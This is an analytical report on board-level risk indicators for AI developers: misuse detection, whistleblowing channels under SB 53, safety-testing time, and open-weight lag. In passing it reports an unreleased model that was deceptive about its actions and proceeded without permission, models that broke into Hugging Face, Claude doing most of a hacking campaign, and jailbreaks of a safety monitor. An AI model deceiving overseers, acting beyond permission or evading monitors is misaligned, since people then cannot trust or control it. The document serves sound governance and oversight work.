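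A company can estimate its detection rate by staging misuse without warning its investigators. If they catch 20 of 50 staged cases, the estimated rate is 40%, and 120 reported cases suggest about 300 actual ones. But with only 50 staged cases, the true rate could be from 26% to 55%, so the actual number of cases could be from about 220 to 450. If the same exercise a year earlier had caught 10 of 50, the range would have been about 300 to 1,000. Because the two ranges overlap, even this company couldn't be confident that misuse had fallen. Real attackers may also be harder to spot than colleagues staging misuse.

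The total also depends on whether the company counts accounts or operations. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to one campaign to copy its model. If a company normally banned 1,000 accounts a month, a campaign of that size would raise the figure above 16,000. Anthropic found that a single subscriber had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service, and that case would add one to the total under either method.

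### Measures that are harder to distort

Sorting cases by severity keeps a few serious ones from getting lost among many minor ones. For influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, Anthropic and OpenAI both use the Breakout Scale, whose six categories measure how far the content spreads. Anthropic's 2026 report describes nine such operations and gives ratings for eight: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four.

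In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) rated an operation Category One. In October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI gave a Category Five rating to a Russian operation in Latin America, the first it had disrupted at that level. Each report covered two groups of accounts, so counting groups would show no change. The category scale measures reach, so companies need other scales for hacking or weapons work.

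The delay between first misuse and detection shows how long attackers could work undisturbed. Investigators can often reconstruct this delay from account logs once they find a case. The average delay can rise when detection improves, because better tools find old cases that the company had missed. The board should therefore see the delay for each serious case as well as the average.

Another useful measure is the share of cases that outsiders found first, although it can fall simply because they have stopped looking. Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with outside tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and the other from OpenAI. Outside discoveries also give a rough estimate of the company's detection rate. If outsiders independently find 20 cases and the company had already caught 8, its detection rate is about 40%.

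In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, but the operator was back within days. To help judge whether bans work, a board could track the share of banned operators who return within 30 days, although a low figure may only mean that the company fails to recognise those who do.

### Why the companies' figures can't be compared

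Anthropic's 2026 report contains more than 35 cases in seven areas of harm, but the company chose them as "the most notable and novel" and gave no total. The count therefore reflects how many cases Anthropic decided to write up. For each operation, Anthropic knew only what went through Claude and what it learned from public sources and partners.

OpenAI's reports vary in scope. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) collected case studies of scams and influence operations. The June report covered only two groups of accounts, and in August the company published a single case about a pro-Russian think tank (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). OpenAI also says it disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. A network can range from a few accounts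 to thousands, so this total is a poor measure of the amount of misuse.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity in Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins at other companies. It can therefore include attacks that didn't use Gemini. It describes the first attacker Google had identified using a zero-day exploit that Google believed was developed with AI.

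Adding the three companies' figures wouldn't work either, because one operation can appear in several reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. For example, Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to write the conversations and other companies' models to produce images and suggest replies.

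Ranking companies by the number of misuse cases they publish would mostly penalise those that investigate and disclose more. For the figures to be comparable, companies would have to agree on what counts as a case, how to rate its severity and which cases to include in the total.

### Escalating by severity and novelty

Under the rule proposed below, misuse counts as new if the model did something in real use that the company's tests had not shown it could do, if a type of user caused harm that only better-resourced users had caused before, or if the company had no category for the harm. The volume of misuse is not a factor.

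| | Trigger level | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Confirmed harm to someone outside the company, or misuse of a new kind | Break-ins at several organisations or any government body, harm from misuse of a new kind, or credible work towards a mass-casualty weapon |
| Who hears | Head of safeguards, within one working day | Chief executive and the board's safety committee, within 24 hours |
| Action | Investigators rate the severity within five working days, and testers check whether existing tests cover the ability used | Only vetted customers keep the functions involved until the committee has reviewed the safeguards, and testers try the attackers' method on the newest model |
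| Who can waive it | Chief executive, in writing | The board's safety committee, in writing, for at most 30 days |

The deadlines run from the first credible evidence, as they do for a suspected theft of model weights. If the investigators can't determine how severe the case is within five working days, the company should treat it as having reached the limit.

The definition of "new" has to be strict. If directors received an urgent notice for every case Anthropic considered notable enough for its 2026 report, they would get about one a week and might soon stop reading them. Under this rule, misuse that is new but has harmed nobody goes only to the head of safeguards. An influence operation like the one Anthropic found in Kenya, which it rated Category One, would probably stay below the limit. The Malian surveillance platform should reach the board even though it involved only one account.

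In the 2025 campaign, the head of safeguards would have heard within a working day of the first evidence that Claude was doing most of the hacking by itself. The first credible evidence of a break-in anywhere would have brought the case to the limit, because harm from a new kind of misuse is enough to reach it. Anthropic worked out the full extent of the campaign in about ten days, so its board would have heard by late September, roughly seven weeks before the public. Anthropic may have told its directors that early, but it hasn't published the date. The campaign probably wouldn't have triggered a rule that alerted the board when cases rose by 20%, because it would have counted as one case, raising a total of 100, for example, to 101.

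The attackers had posed as security testers, so restricting Claude's hacking functions once the limit was reached would also have hurt real testers, who use them to find flaws before criminals do. Directors might reasonably have granted a short waiver while Anthropic checked who was using the functions. Testing the attackers' method would have been easier to justify, since it could have shown what other attackers could do with it.

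Before mid-September, the attackers were already at work but Anthropic hadn't noticed them, so no escalation rule could have helped. A board would need to know the date of the first misuse to judge how serious the delay in detection was.

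## Staff concerns at OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's quarterly reporting rule

Employees can often see a problem before a test or an investigator finds it. They may know that a safety test was too weak, or that a colleague left a bad result out of a summary. Their warnings can therefore be a leading indicator, unlike misuse reports, which are lagging. But a board hears only the warnings staff are willing to give, and until 2024 OpenAI's contracts gave departing employees a strong reason to keep quiet.

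### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to keep equity they had already earned. Equity can be a large part of pay at a start-up, so a critic could lose a lot of money. OpenAI dropped the policy after it became public. According to The Information, whistleblowers also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a second dispute in July 2024, over confidentiality agreements that insiders considered far too restrictive.

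Safety staff were leaving OpenAI at the same time. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. OpenAI dissolved the team they had led, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, told Fortune in August that OpenAI's long-term safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

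In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, to allow open criticism, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This request is the hardest to grant because some confidential information, such as how a company protects its model weights, is dangerous to publish.

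### New policies and new firings

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, criticised the three-page document partly because OpenAI's lawyers, whose job is to protect the company, ran the process. OpenAI later replaced it with a 13-page policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. A compliance team now coordinates the process, and AI safety concerns have their own category and reviewers. The policy still includes no indicators of how well the process works.

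Other companies were slower to publish their policies. When AIWI campaigned for publication in 2025, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. Anthropic published a partial policy that December. By late January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs.

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three dispute this and say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

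*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) gives more of the employees' side. Korbak had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch leads AIWI and his two co-authors share his view, so the piece is advocacy as well as evidence.

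Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, and an employee who cares about safety can still break a reasonable rule. But even if the firings were justified, they may discourage other staff from speaking up, because colleagues see the dismissals but not the evidence behind them. If staff raise fewer concerns in the following months, the board shouldn't assume that the company has become safer.

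### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or by name. They can choose between several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. This improves on the version that AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) described, in which such reports went to Anthropic's president.

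Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, document its findings and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

Requiring both conditions keeps trivial reports from interrupting directors, but it can delay a serious one. Suppose an engineer reports in January that someone removed a dangerous result from a model's test summary, and the investigation takes ten weeks. The duty to give prompt notice begins only when the investigators confirm the report, and Anthropic may have released the model by then. The quarterly update might come first, depending on its timing.

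The rule also covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks that Anthropic is following its policy but that the policy is dangerous has nothing to report. Anthropic partly deals with this by giving at least 200 employees its unredacted Risk Reports, which set out the company's case that its models' risks are acceptable. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received the unredacted reports. They now get a version with minimal redactions, which protects secrets but lets fewer people check the full argument. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

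### What SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 added a whistleblower section to the state's Labor Code (reproduced by FindLaw). A large frontier developer must have a "reasonable internal process" that lets employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The developer must give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and its response.

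At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, this duty doesn't apply to that person. The company must share the reports themselves, so a dashboard entry such as "three concerns, all closed" would not be enough. This is sensible because directors can judge a concern much better from its content than from a count.

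| | SB 53 | Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy | OpenAI's 2026 policy, as AIWI describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters covered | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act's transparency rules | A possible breach of the scaling policy | AI safety concerns, including breaches of the Preparedness Framework |
| Updates to the reporter | Monthly | None specified | Acknowledgement in 2 business days and an update within 30 days |
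| Regular reports to directors | Quarterly | Quarterly | None specified |
| Urgent reports to directors | None required | Prompt notice of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk | Possible review by the board's safety committee |

OpenAI must follow the law regardless of what its policy omits, and AIWI notes that the company may already send its directors quarterly reports. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the law's definition of a large frontier developer in January 2026. The definition requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million.

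The act guarantees the anonymous channel only to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI points out that this could mean a small safety team or a large share of the company, including everyone who works on information security. The act doesn't protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict who can use its channel.

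The test for protection against retaliation is also stricter than the test for using the channel. Good faith is enough to make a report, but employees are protected only if they have "reasonable cause" for their belief. An employee could therefore use the channel properly, have their identity exposed and still have no claim under this section. Employees who do qualify need only show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the minimum revenue for a large developer, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit.

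The law also limits who can receive a protected report. The list includes the state Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues, but not outside evaluators. Someone in Korbak's position may therefore have little protection under this section if the company decides that they told an evaluator too much.

California's SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an annual summary of the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed, starting in January 2027 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The summary won't cover concerns that stay inside a company, so readers can't use it to judge how well internal reporting channels work.

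### Six candidate indicators

AIWI recommends that companies track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters are with the process. A board could build on that list:

| Candidate indicator | Why a rise may be bad | Why a rise may be harmless or good |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per hundred staff | More problems | More trust in the channel |
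| Share of reports substantiated | More real breaches | Better investigations, though staff may be reporting only what they can prove |
| Days to close a report | Neglect | Harder cases and more thorough work |
| Retaliation complaints | More retaliation | Staff have started to trust the complaints process |
| Departures from safety teams | Loss of confidence in the company | Better offers elsewhere |
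| Launch reviews with a recorded objection | Riskier launches | Staff feel free to disagree |

Each indicator needs supporting detail. The board should see the age of the oldest open case as well as the median number of days to close a report. When dissent is recorded, the board should also see whether the objection reached the person who made the final decision. If fifty launch reviews in a row produce no objection, staff may have learned that objecting is pointless.

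Departures are a useful indicator because employees can't easily hide them, but a few are normal. A team of 30 with 15% annual turnover would lose four or five people a year. The net fall of 14 that Kokotajlo described at OpenAI is far too large to be ordinary turnover. Exit interviews can help explain such a fall if someone outside the team conducts them and the board can read the notes. Otherwise directors may first learn why people left from the press. For example, *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (KPRC AM 950, 2026) covered an October 2026 essay in which David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, criticised the company's culture.

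### What two million reports show

The best large-scale evidence on how to interpret report counts comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The data came from NAVEX, a seller of reporting systems that Anthropic also uses for anonymous reports. The study examined how much detail the reports contained, how managers reviewed them and how the reviews ended.

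Firms whose employees made more internal reports had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less when they had them. A 2018 summary of an earlier version of the study put the difference at 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years. These figures compare firms one standard deviation apart in their use of the reporting system, a sizeable but common gap. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) interprets a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early.

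The study does not prove that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits, because well-run firms may both invite more reports and break fewer laws. The firms that used their systems more were also typically older and more profitable. But the finding is strong evidence against treating a low number of reports as good news. Many executive teams nevertheless told compliance officers their goal was zero reports, according to NAVEX's *whistleblowers are a sign of healthy companies*. A company can reach that goal by not telling employees the system exists. In a 2014 survey that the article cites, nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

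The study's findings only partly apply to AI safety teams. Most firms in the study were not AI developers, and many reports were about matters such as theft, harassment or false accounts, where a rule usually separates right from wrong. A safety researcher's concern is often a judgement, such as that a test gave the model too little time. The study also measured outcomes by fines and lawsuits, and a company can have few of either until its model helps cause a disaster.

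The numbers are also too small. Suppose staff make 1.5 reports a year per hundred employees (an invented rate) and that reports arrive at random:

| | Expected reports a year | Chance of no reports in a quarter | Chance of no reports in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company of 2,000 | 30 | Under 0.1% | Almost nil |
| Safety team of 40 | 0.6 | 86% | 55% |

If no one in the company made a report for a whole quarter, that would be a clear warning that the channel has failed. A year without reports from the safety team alone is almost no evidence of a problem, because if fear halved the team's reporting rate, the chance of such a year would rise only from 55% to 74%. A board therefore couldn't distinguish a frightened team from a contented one by counting its reports.

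### Anonymity in a team of forty

An anonymous form gives little protection to someone whose report contains a fact that only four people know. An executive who reads it has a one in four chance of guessing who wrote it, and a better chance if one of the four objected in a meeting. SB 53's quarterly rule can make this worse because it requires the company to share the reports with its officers and excludes only those accused of wrongdoing, so the reporter's boss may read the text.

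An independent person could receive the report, check the facts and remove details that identify the author. Directors would get the full version only when they needed it to judge the danger. The company should also warn employees that their wording may identify them, because those who wrongly believe they are anonymous may take a risk they would otherwise avoid.

The fear of retaliation is reasonable. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had the whistleblowers in 95% of documented retaliation cases. The second figure covers only people who suffered retaliation, so it can't show how likely retaliation is for someone who reports internally, but it does show that official channels don't always protect the people who use them.

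A survey can reach people who would never file a report. One method protects each answer with a coin toss. Every employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and otherwise answers truthfully whether they have held back a serious safety concern in the past quarter. A "yes" then reveals little about any one person, but the company can still estimate the total:

share who held back a concern = 2 × share who answered "yes" − 1

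If 60% answer "yes", about 20% of staff have held back a concern. With 400 employees, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, which is small enough to spot a serious problem. With 40 employees, it is about 30 points, so the true share could be anything from zero to half. A company-wide survey can therefore be both private and informative, but a small team has to give up some privacy or some accuracy.

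### When one report is enough

A serious report should reach the board even if it is the only one. Only one person may have seen an altered test result, for example, so a second report might never come. The main objection is that a mistaken or angry employee could take up directors' time or delay a launch by filing a complaint. The company can limit this by requiring the report to be credible, meaning that it names a document, event or reading that someone else can check. The reporter shouldn't have to prove the allegation, because that is the investigators' job.

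| | Trigger level | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A credible report that someone broke a safety rule or left evidence out of a launch review | A credible report that severe harm could follow, that an executive hid or changed a risk reading, or that someone punished a reporter |
| Who hears | Head of compliance, within two working days | The board's safety committee, within 24 hours, excluding anyone the report accuses |
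| Action | Someone outside the reporter's management chain investigates and updates the reporter every month | The committee appoints an independent investigator, and any launch that the report concerns waits for up to five working days while the committee decides whether to extend the delay |
| Who can waive it | Nobody | The committee, in writing, with reasons that it gives to the reporter |

The five-day wait is a judgement call. It gives the committee time to look at the evidence, and the committee can end the wait on the first day if the document turns out to be harmless. If a company received 30 reports a year and three reached the limit, directors would get an urgent notice about once every four months.

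The committee should also review any plan to dismiss someone who has raised a safety concern in the past year. For a suspected leak, the company could suspend the person's access immediately and delay any dismissal until the review is over. Such a review would have let OpenAI's directors compare the company's evidence with the three researchers' accounts in October 2026, before the firings took effect. They may have done so anyway, but OpenAI hasn't published what its board knew.

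## Testing time and missed reviews in model launches

Staff who object to a launch often do so because the company cut a test short or skipped a review. Process-health indicators count these lapses directly, so the board doesn't have to wait for someone to complain. They measure whether people did the safety work, not how dangerous the model is, so a company can complete every review and still release a dangerous model.

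The main advantage of process-health indicators is that they are available before launch. A board can learn the day before a release that a required test has no result, whereas a company can report misuse only after it happens. They also show how far to trust the other readings. A low hacking score gives little reassurance about the launch model if testers measured it on a version from six weeks earlier.

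### A week for GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, the first major model to which it could apply its Preparedness Framework. The testers had one week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, three people told the Washington Post that the safety team felt pressure to meet the leadership's launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one anonymous source said. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

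A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team said the week was long enough to complete the tests, according to Barrett Media's *OpenAI Employees Believe Company Rushed Safety Protocol on GPT4-Omni* (2024). Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reported that a spokesman admitted the launch was stressful for the safety team but denied that the company cut corners. Both accounts could be true, because the staff who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, as the Sun Journal noted, and a week may be enough to confirm that a model is well below a threshold.

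A launch schedule that allows only enough time to run the checks leaves no time to fix the problems they find. Suppose a launch involves ten independent checks, each with a 10% chance of finding a problem that takes several days to repair. The chance that at least one check finds such a problem is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10), so a company on this schedule will usually have to delay the launch or release the model with a known problem.

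OpenAI has since shown that it can abandon a launch date. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, days or weeks before the planned launch. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

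Testing time became a public issue again in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called the change "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). A few days later OpenAI published a new version of its framework, in which it effectively replied that it could now improve and release models more often, so it wanted automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them.

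### Safety reports that arrive late

Outsiders can see when a company published a model's test results, but usually not how long it tested the model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Google said it had already tested the model and had held back the document because the release was experimental. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI had launched its Deep Research tool before publishing a safety report in February 2025.

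Chinese developers publish safety results late much more often, when they publish them at all. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study of 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and nine of those had results at or before launch.

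A late report is weak evidence of late testing, since a company can finish its tests and still take weeks to write them up. SemiAnalysis also acknowledged that the Chinese companies may have tested in private. A board can ask for the test logs to see when testing took place. It also needs a definition of "release" that covers experimental versions, because people can misuse a model whatever the company calls it.

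### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguard

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High in cybersecurity, without protections against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. For such models, the framework's safeguards include these protections whenever the company uses the model internally on a large scale. Nolan reported that such a breach could lead to fines in the millions of dollars under SB 53.

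OpenAI replied that the protections are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. I think the critics have the better reading, because the safeguard itself has no such condition. OpenAI's reading has some support, since the framework mentions long-range autonomy in its description of the risk, in the column next to the safeguards.

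OpenAI also had little evidence that the model lacked this autonomy. It had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes, which its experts and Safety Advisory Group judged sufficient. The company was much more cautious about hacking ability, treating the model as High because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had applied the same standard to autonomy, it would probably have needed the extra protections, which it didn't have. By its own account, its internal monitoring checked activity only afterwards and fell short of what a formal safeguards report would need.

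The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

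For a board, the most worrying part is that OpenAI published the new interpretation in the same document that announced the model. Whichever interpretation is right, someone at the company decided before launch that a listed safeguard didn't apply. That decision had the same effect as a waiver, but a count of formal waivers wouldn't have included it.

### Anthropic's three late days

Anthropic's first policy required it to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. According to its *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the testers used the extra time to improve the evaluations. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

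Staff may miss a deadline like this because they neglected the tests, because they were improving them, or because the deadline was badly set. Anthropic gives the last two reasons, and its account is plausible, since three days is about 3% of the interval and the models still tested well below the thresholds. But a company that had neglected its testing could give the same explanation. The best way to tell the difference is to require testers to ask for more time before the deadline, with a reason and a new date. Anthropic does not mention such a request in its account.

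The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had led it to underestimate the models substantially. But such omissions are more serious than a three-day delay because they can hide a dangerous ability, which a delay that short is unlikely to do. An indicator that tracked only deadlines would have missed these omissions.

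Doubling the interval also lets a model improve for twice as long before anyone checks it. Anthropic could have kept three months and allowed a short extension, or changed what the deadline applied to. One commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* understood the old rule as a deadline for finishing the evaluations and the new one as a deadline for starting them. A deadline for starting gives testers less reason to rush, but it needs a second limit on how long they can take.

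### Five indicators

All five indicators below depend on the definition of the final version, which here means the exact model weights that customers will use, together with the instructions and safeguards around them. Testing starts again if the company trains the model further, but if it changes only a safeguard, it has to repeat only the safeguard tests. The last column shows how much of each reading an outsider could get from GPT-5.3-Codex's system card.

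| Indicator | Definition | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | Working days from fixing the final version until anyone outside the company can use it | No figure |
| Completion | Required tests with a valid result on the final version, divided by all tests on the list when testing began | No overall figure, but OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks in one hacking test, because of technical problems |
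| Open reviews | Reviews without a signed decision, plus serious findings without a confirmed repair, at release | Six universal jailbreaks of a monitoring system, which OpenAI planned to fix |
| Waivers | Requirements that someone dropped, postponed or interpreted more loosely, with the person's name, the date and the reason | No formal waivers, but one looser interpretation |
| Outside testing time | Working days with the final version for whichever outside team had the fewest | "Early access" for two government bodies, without dates |

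The completion rate uses the list of tests as it stood when testing began, so nobody can raise the rate by deleting a test. It also counts only results from the final version, which can make a big difference. OpenAI reported 3,526 hours of expert attacks on the monitoring system for GPT-5.3-Codex, all of them while the monitor was protecting earlier models. OpenAI expected the new model to change the results only slightly, which is reasonable because the monitor was the main target. But the company also changed the monitor's settings and the underlying policy during the testing. Under this definition, the work would count as preparation, and OpenAI would have to repeat at least part of it on the final version.

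Two outside testers, Irregular and Apollo Research, had a similar problem because they evaluated what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" rather than the final one. That may be good enough if the remaining changes were small. OpenAI can check by rerunning a sample of the outside tests on the final version and comparing the scores.

Even a 100% completion rate covers only the listed dangers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The existing pre-release tests had not caught these failures, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests. This case is also a good reason to record the same five readings for a model's first wide use by staff, which can come well before its release.

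### Which readings should stop a launch

An indicator reading should block a launch if it means the company doesn't know whether a severe risk is under control. If the reading often has an innocent explanation, a signed explanation is enough for the launch to go ahead. The numbers in this section are judgements.

| Reading | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A test for a severe risk has no valid result on the final version | Launch stops |
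| A review of a severe risk has no signed decision | Launch stops |
| A safeguard in the company's policy is missing, or someone has interpreted the requirement more loosely | Launch stops unless the board's safety committee consents in writing |
| The testing window is under 10 working days | Signed explanation |
| An outside team had the final version for under 5 working days | Signed explanation |
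| Any other required test has no result | Signed explanation, with a date for finishing it |
| A scheduled evaluation will be up to 14 days late | Signed explanation before the deadline |

The 10 days include one for automated tests, five for work by experts and outside testers, and four for repairs and retesting. The executive who set the launch date should sign the explanation, and the head of testing should state whether they agree. The board's safety committee should get both before the launch. OpenAI already promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could change that conclusion, so adding a few lines about testing time would take little work.

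Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to explain GPT-4o's single week, and Anthropic its three days. OpenAI could not have launched GPT-5.3-Codex until the board's committee ruled on the disputed safeguard. The ruling might have taken only a day or two, and the directors could still have accepted OpenAI's interpretation, but they would have had to decide before the launch, with access to the evidence on autonomy.

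Executives under pressure may sign an explanation for every launch, so the board should count the explanations. If more than half of a year's launches need one, the board should either lengthen the schedule or admit that the limit is wrong. It should be stricter about blocks, because they stop working as limits if the committee regularly waives them.

### Whether automation makes days a poor measure

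The strongest objection to using testing time as a risk indicator is that a computer can now do in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, so a fall from six months to one week could reflect better tools. Testing time is also a poor measure of the testers' skill. In the GPT-5.3-Codex tests, OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none.

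The total time spent on testing and repairs before a launch can fall without any loss of care. Suppose a company used to spend 20 working days running tests and 10 on expert study and repairs. If automation makes the tests ten times faster, the total falls from 30 days to 12, and the experts still have their 10 days. If the total falls to 5, however, the experts have only 3. A board that sees only the total can't tell how much of the fall came from automation, so the company should report the time for automated tests separately from the time for expert study and repairs.

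Some automated work also takes a long time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. A test that stopped after an afternoon would have missed those results. As models work alone for longer, tests will have to run longer too, unless the models also get faster.

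Automated testing is most helpful before the final version exists. A company that runs the full set of tests every week during training will know most of the answers in advance, so a short testing period at the end may be enough. The executive could say this in the signed explanation and attach the weekly results.

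## Open-weight models and outside threats: indicators beyond the company

The harm a launch could do depends partly on which other models people can already use, so a company can misjudge it even after finishing every pre-launch test and review. Suppose 100 criminal groups want a model that writes attack code, and only one company has such a model. If the company keeps it private, none of the groups can use one. If another developer then publishes the weights of an equally capable model and 90 of the groups manage to run it, keeping the first model private stops only the other 10.

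Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. In this example, the marginal risk of the company's model has fallen by 90%, while the number of criminal groups with a model that writes attack code has risen from 0 to 90. A board that tracked only marginal risk would see an improvement even though the overall danger had increased.

Withholding a model gives defenders time to prepare until an open-weight model catches up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. Published weights can't be recalled, so defenders can't regain this time once it ends. A useful outside indicator is therefore the open-weight lag, the time since a closed model first reached the level of today's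 best open-weight model. Parity is the point at which an open-weight model matches the best closed one.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It combined many benchmarks into a single score for each model. For each day in that period, it then found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. This test is generous to open-weight models, which counted as level if they won in at least 5% of repeated resamplings of the benchmark scores. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

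CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI compares an open-weight model's ability with those of earlier American models, and in May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report implied a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that aren't public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found longer lags on private tests (8–10 months) than on public ones (4–6 months).

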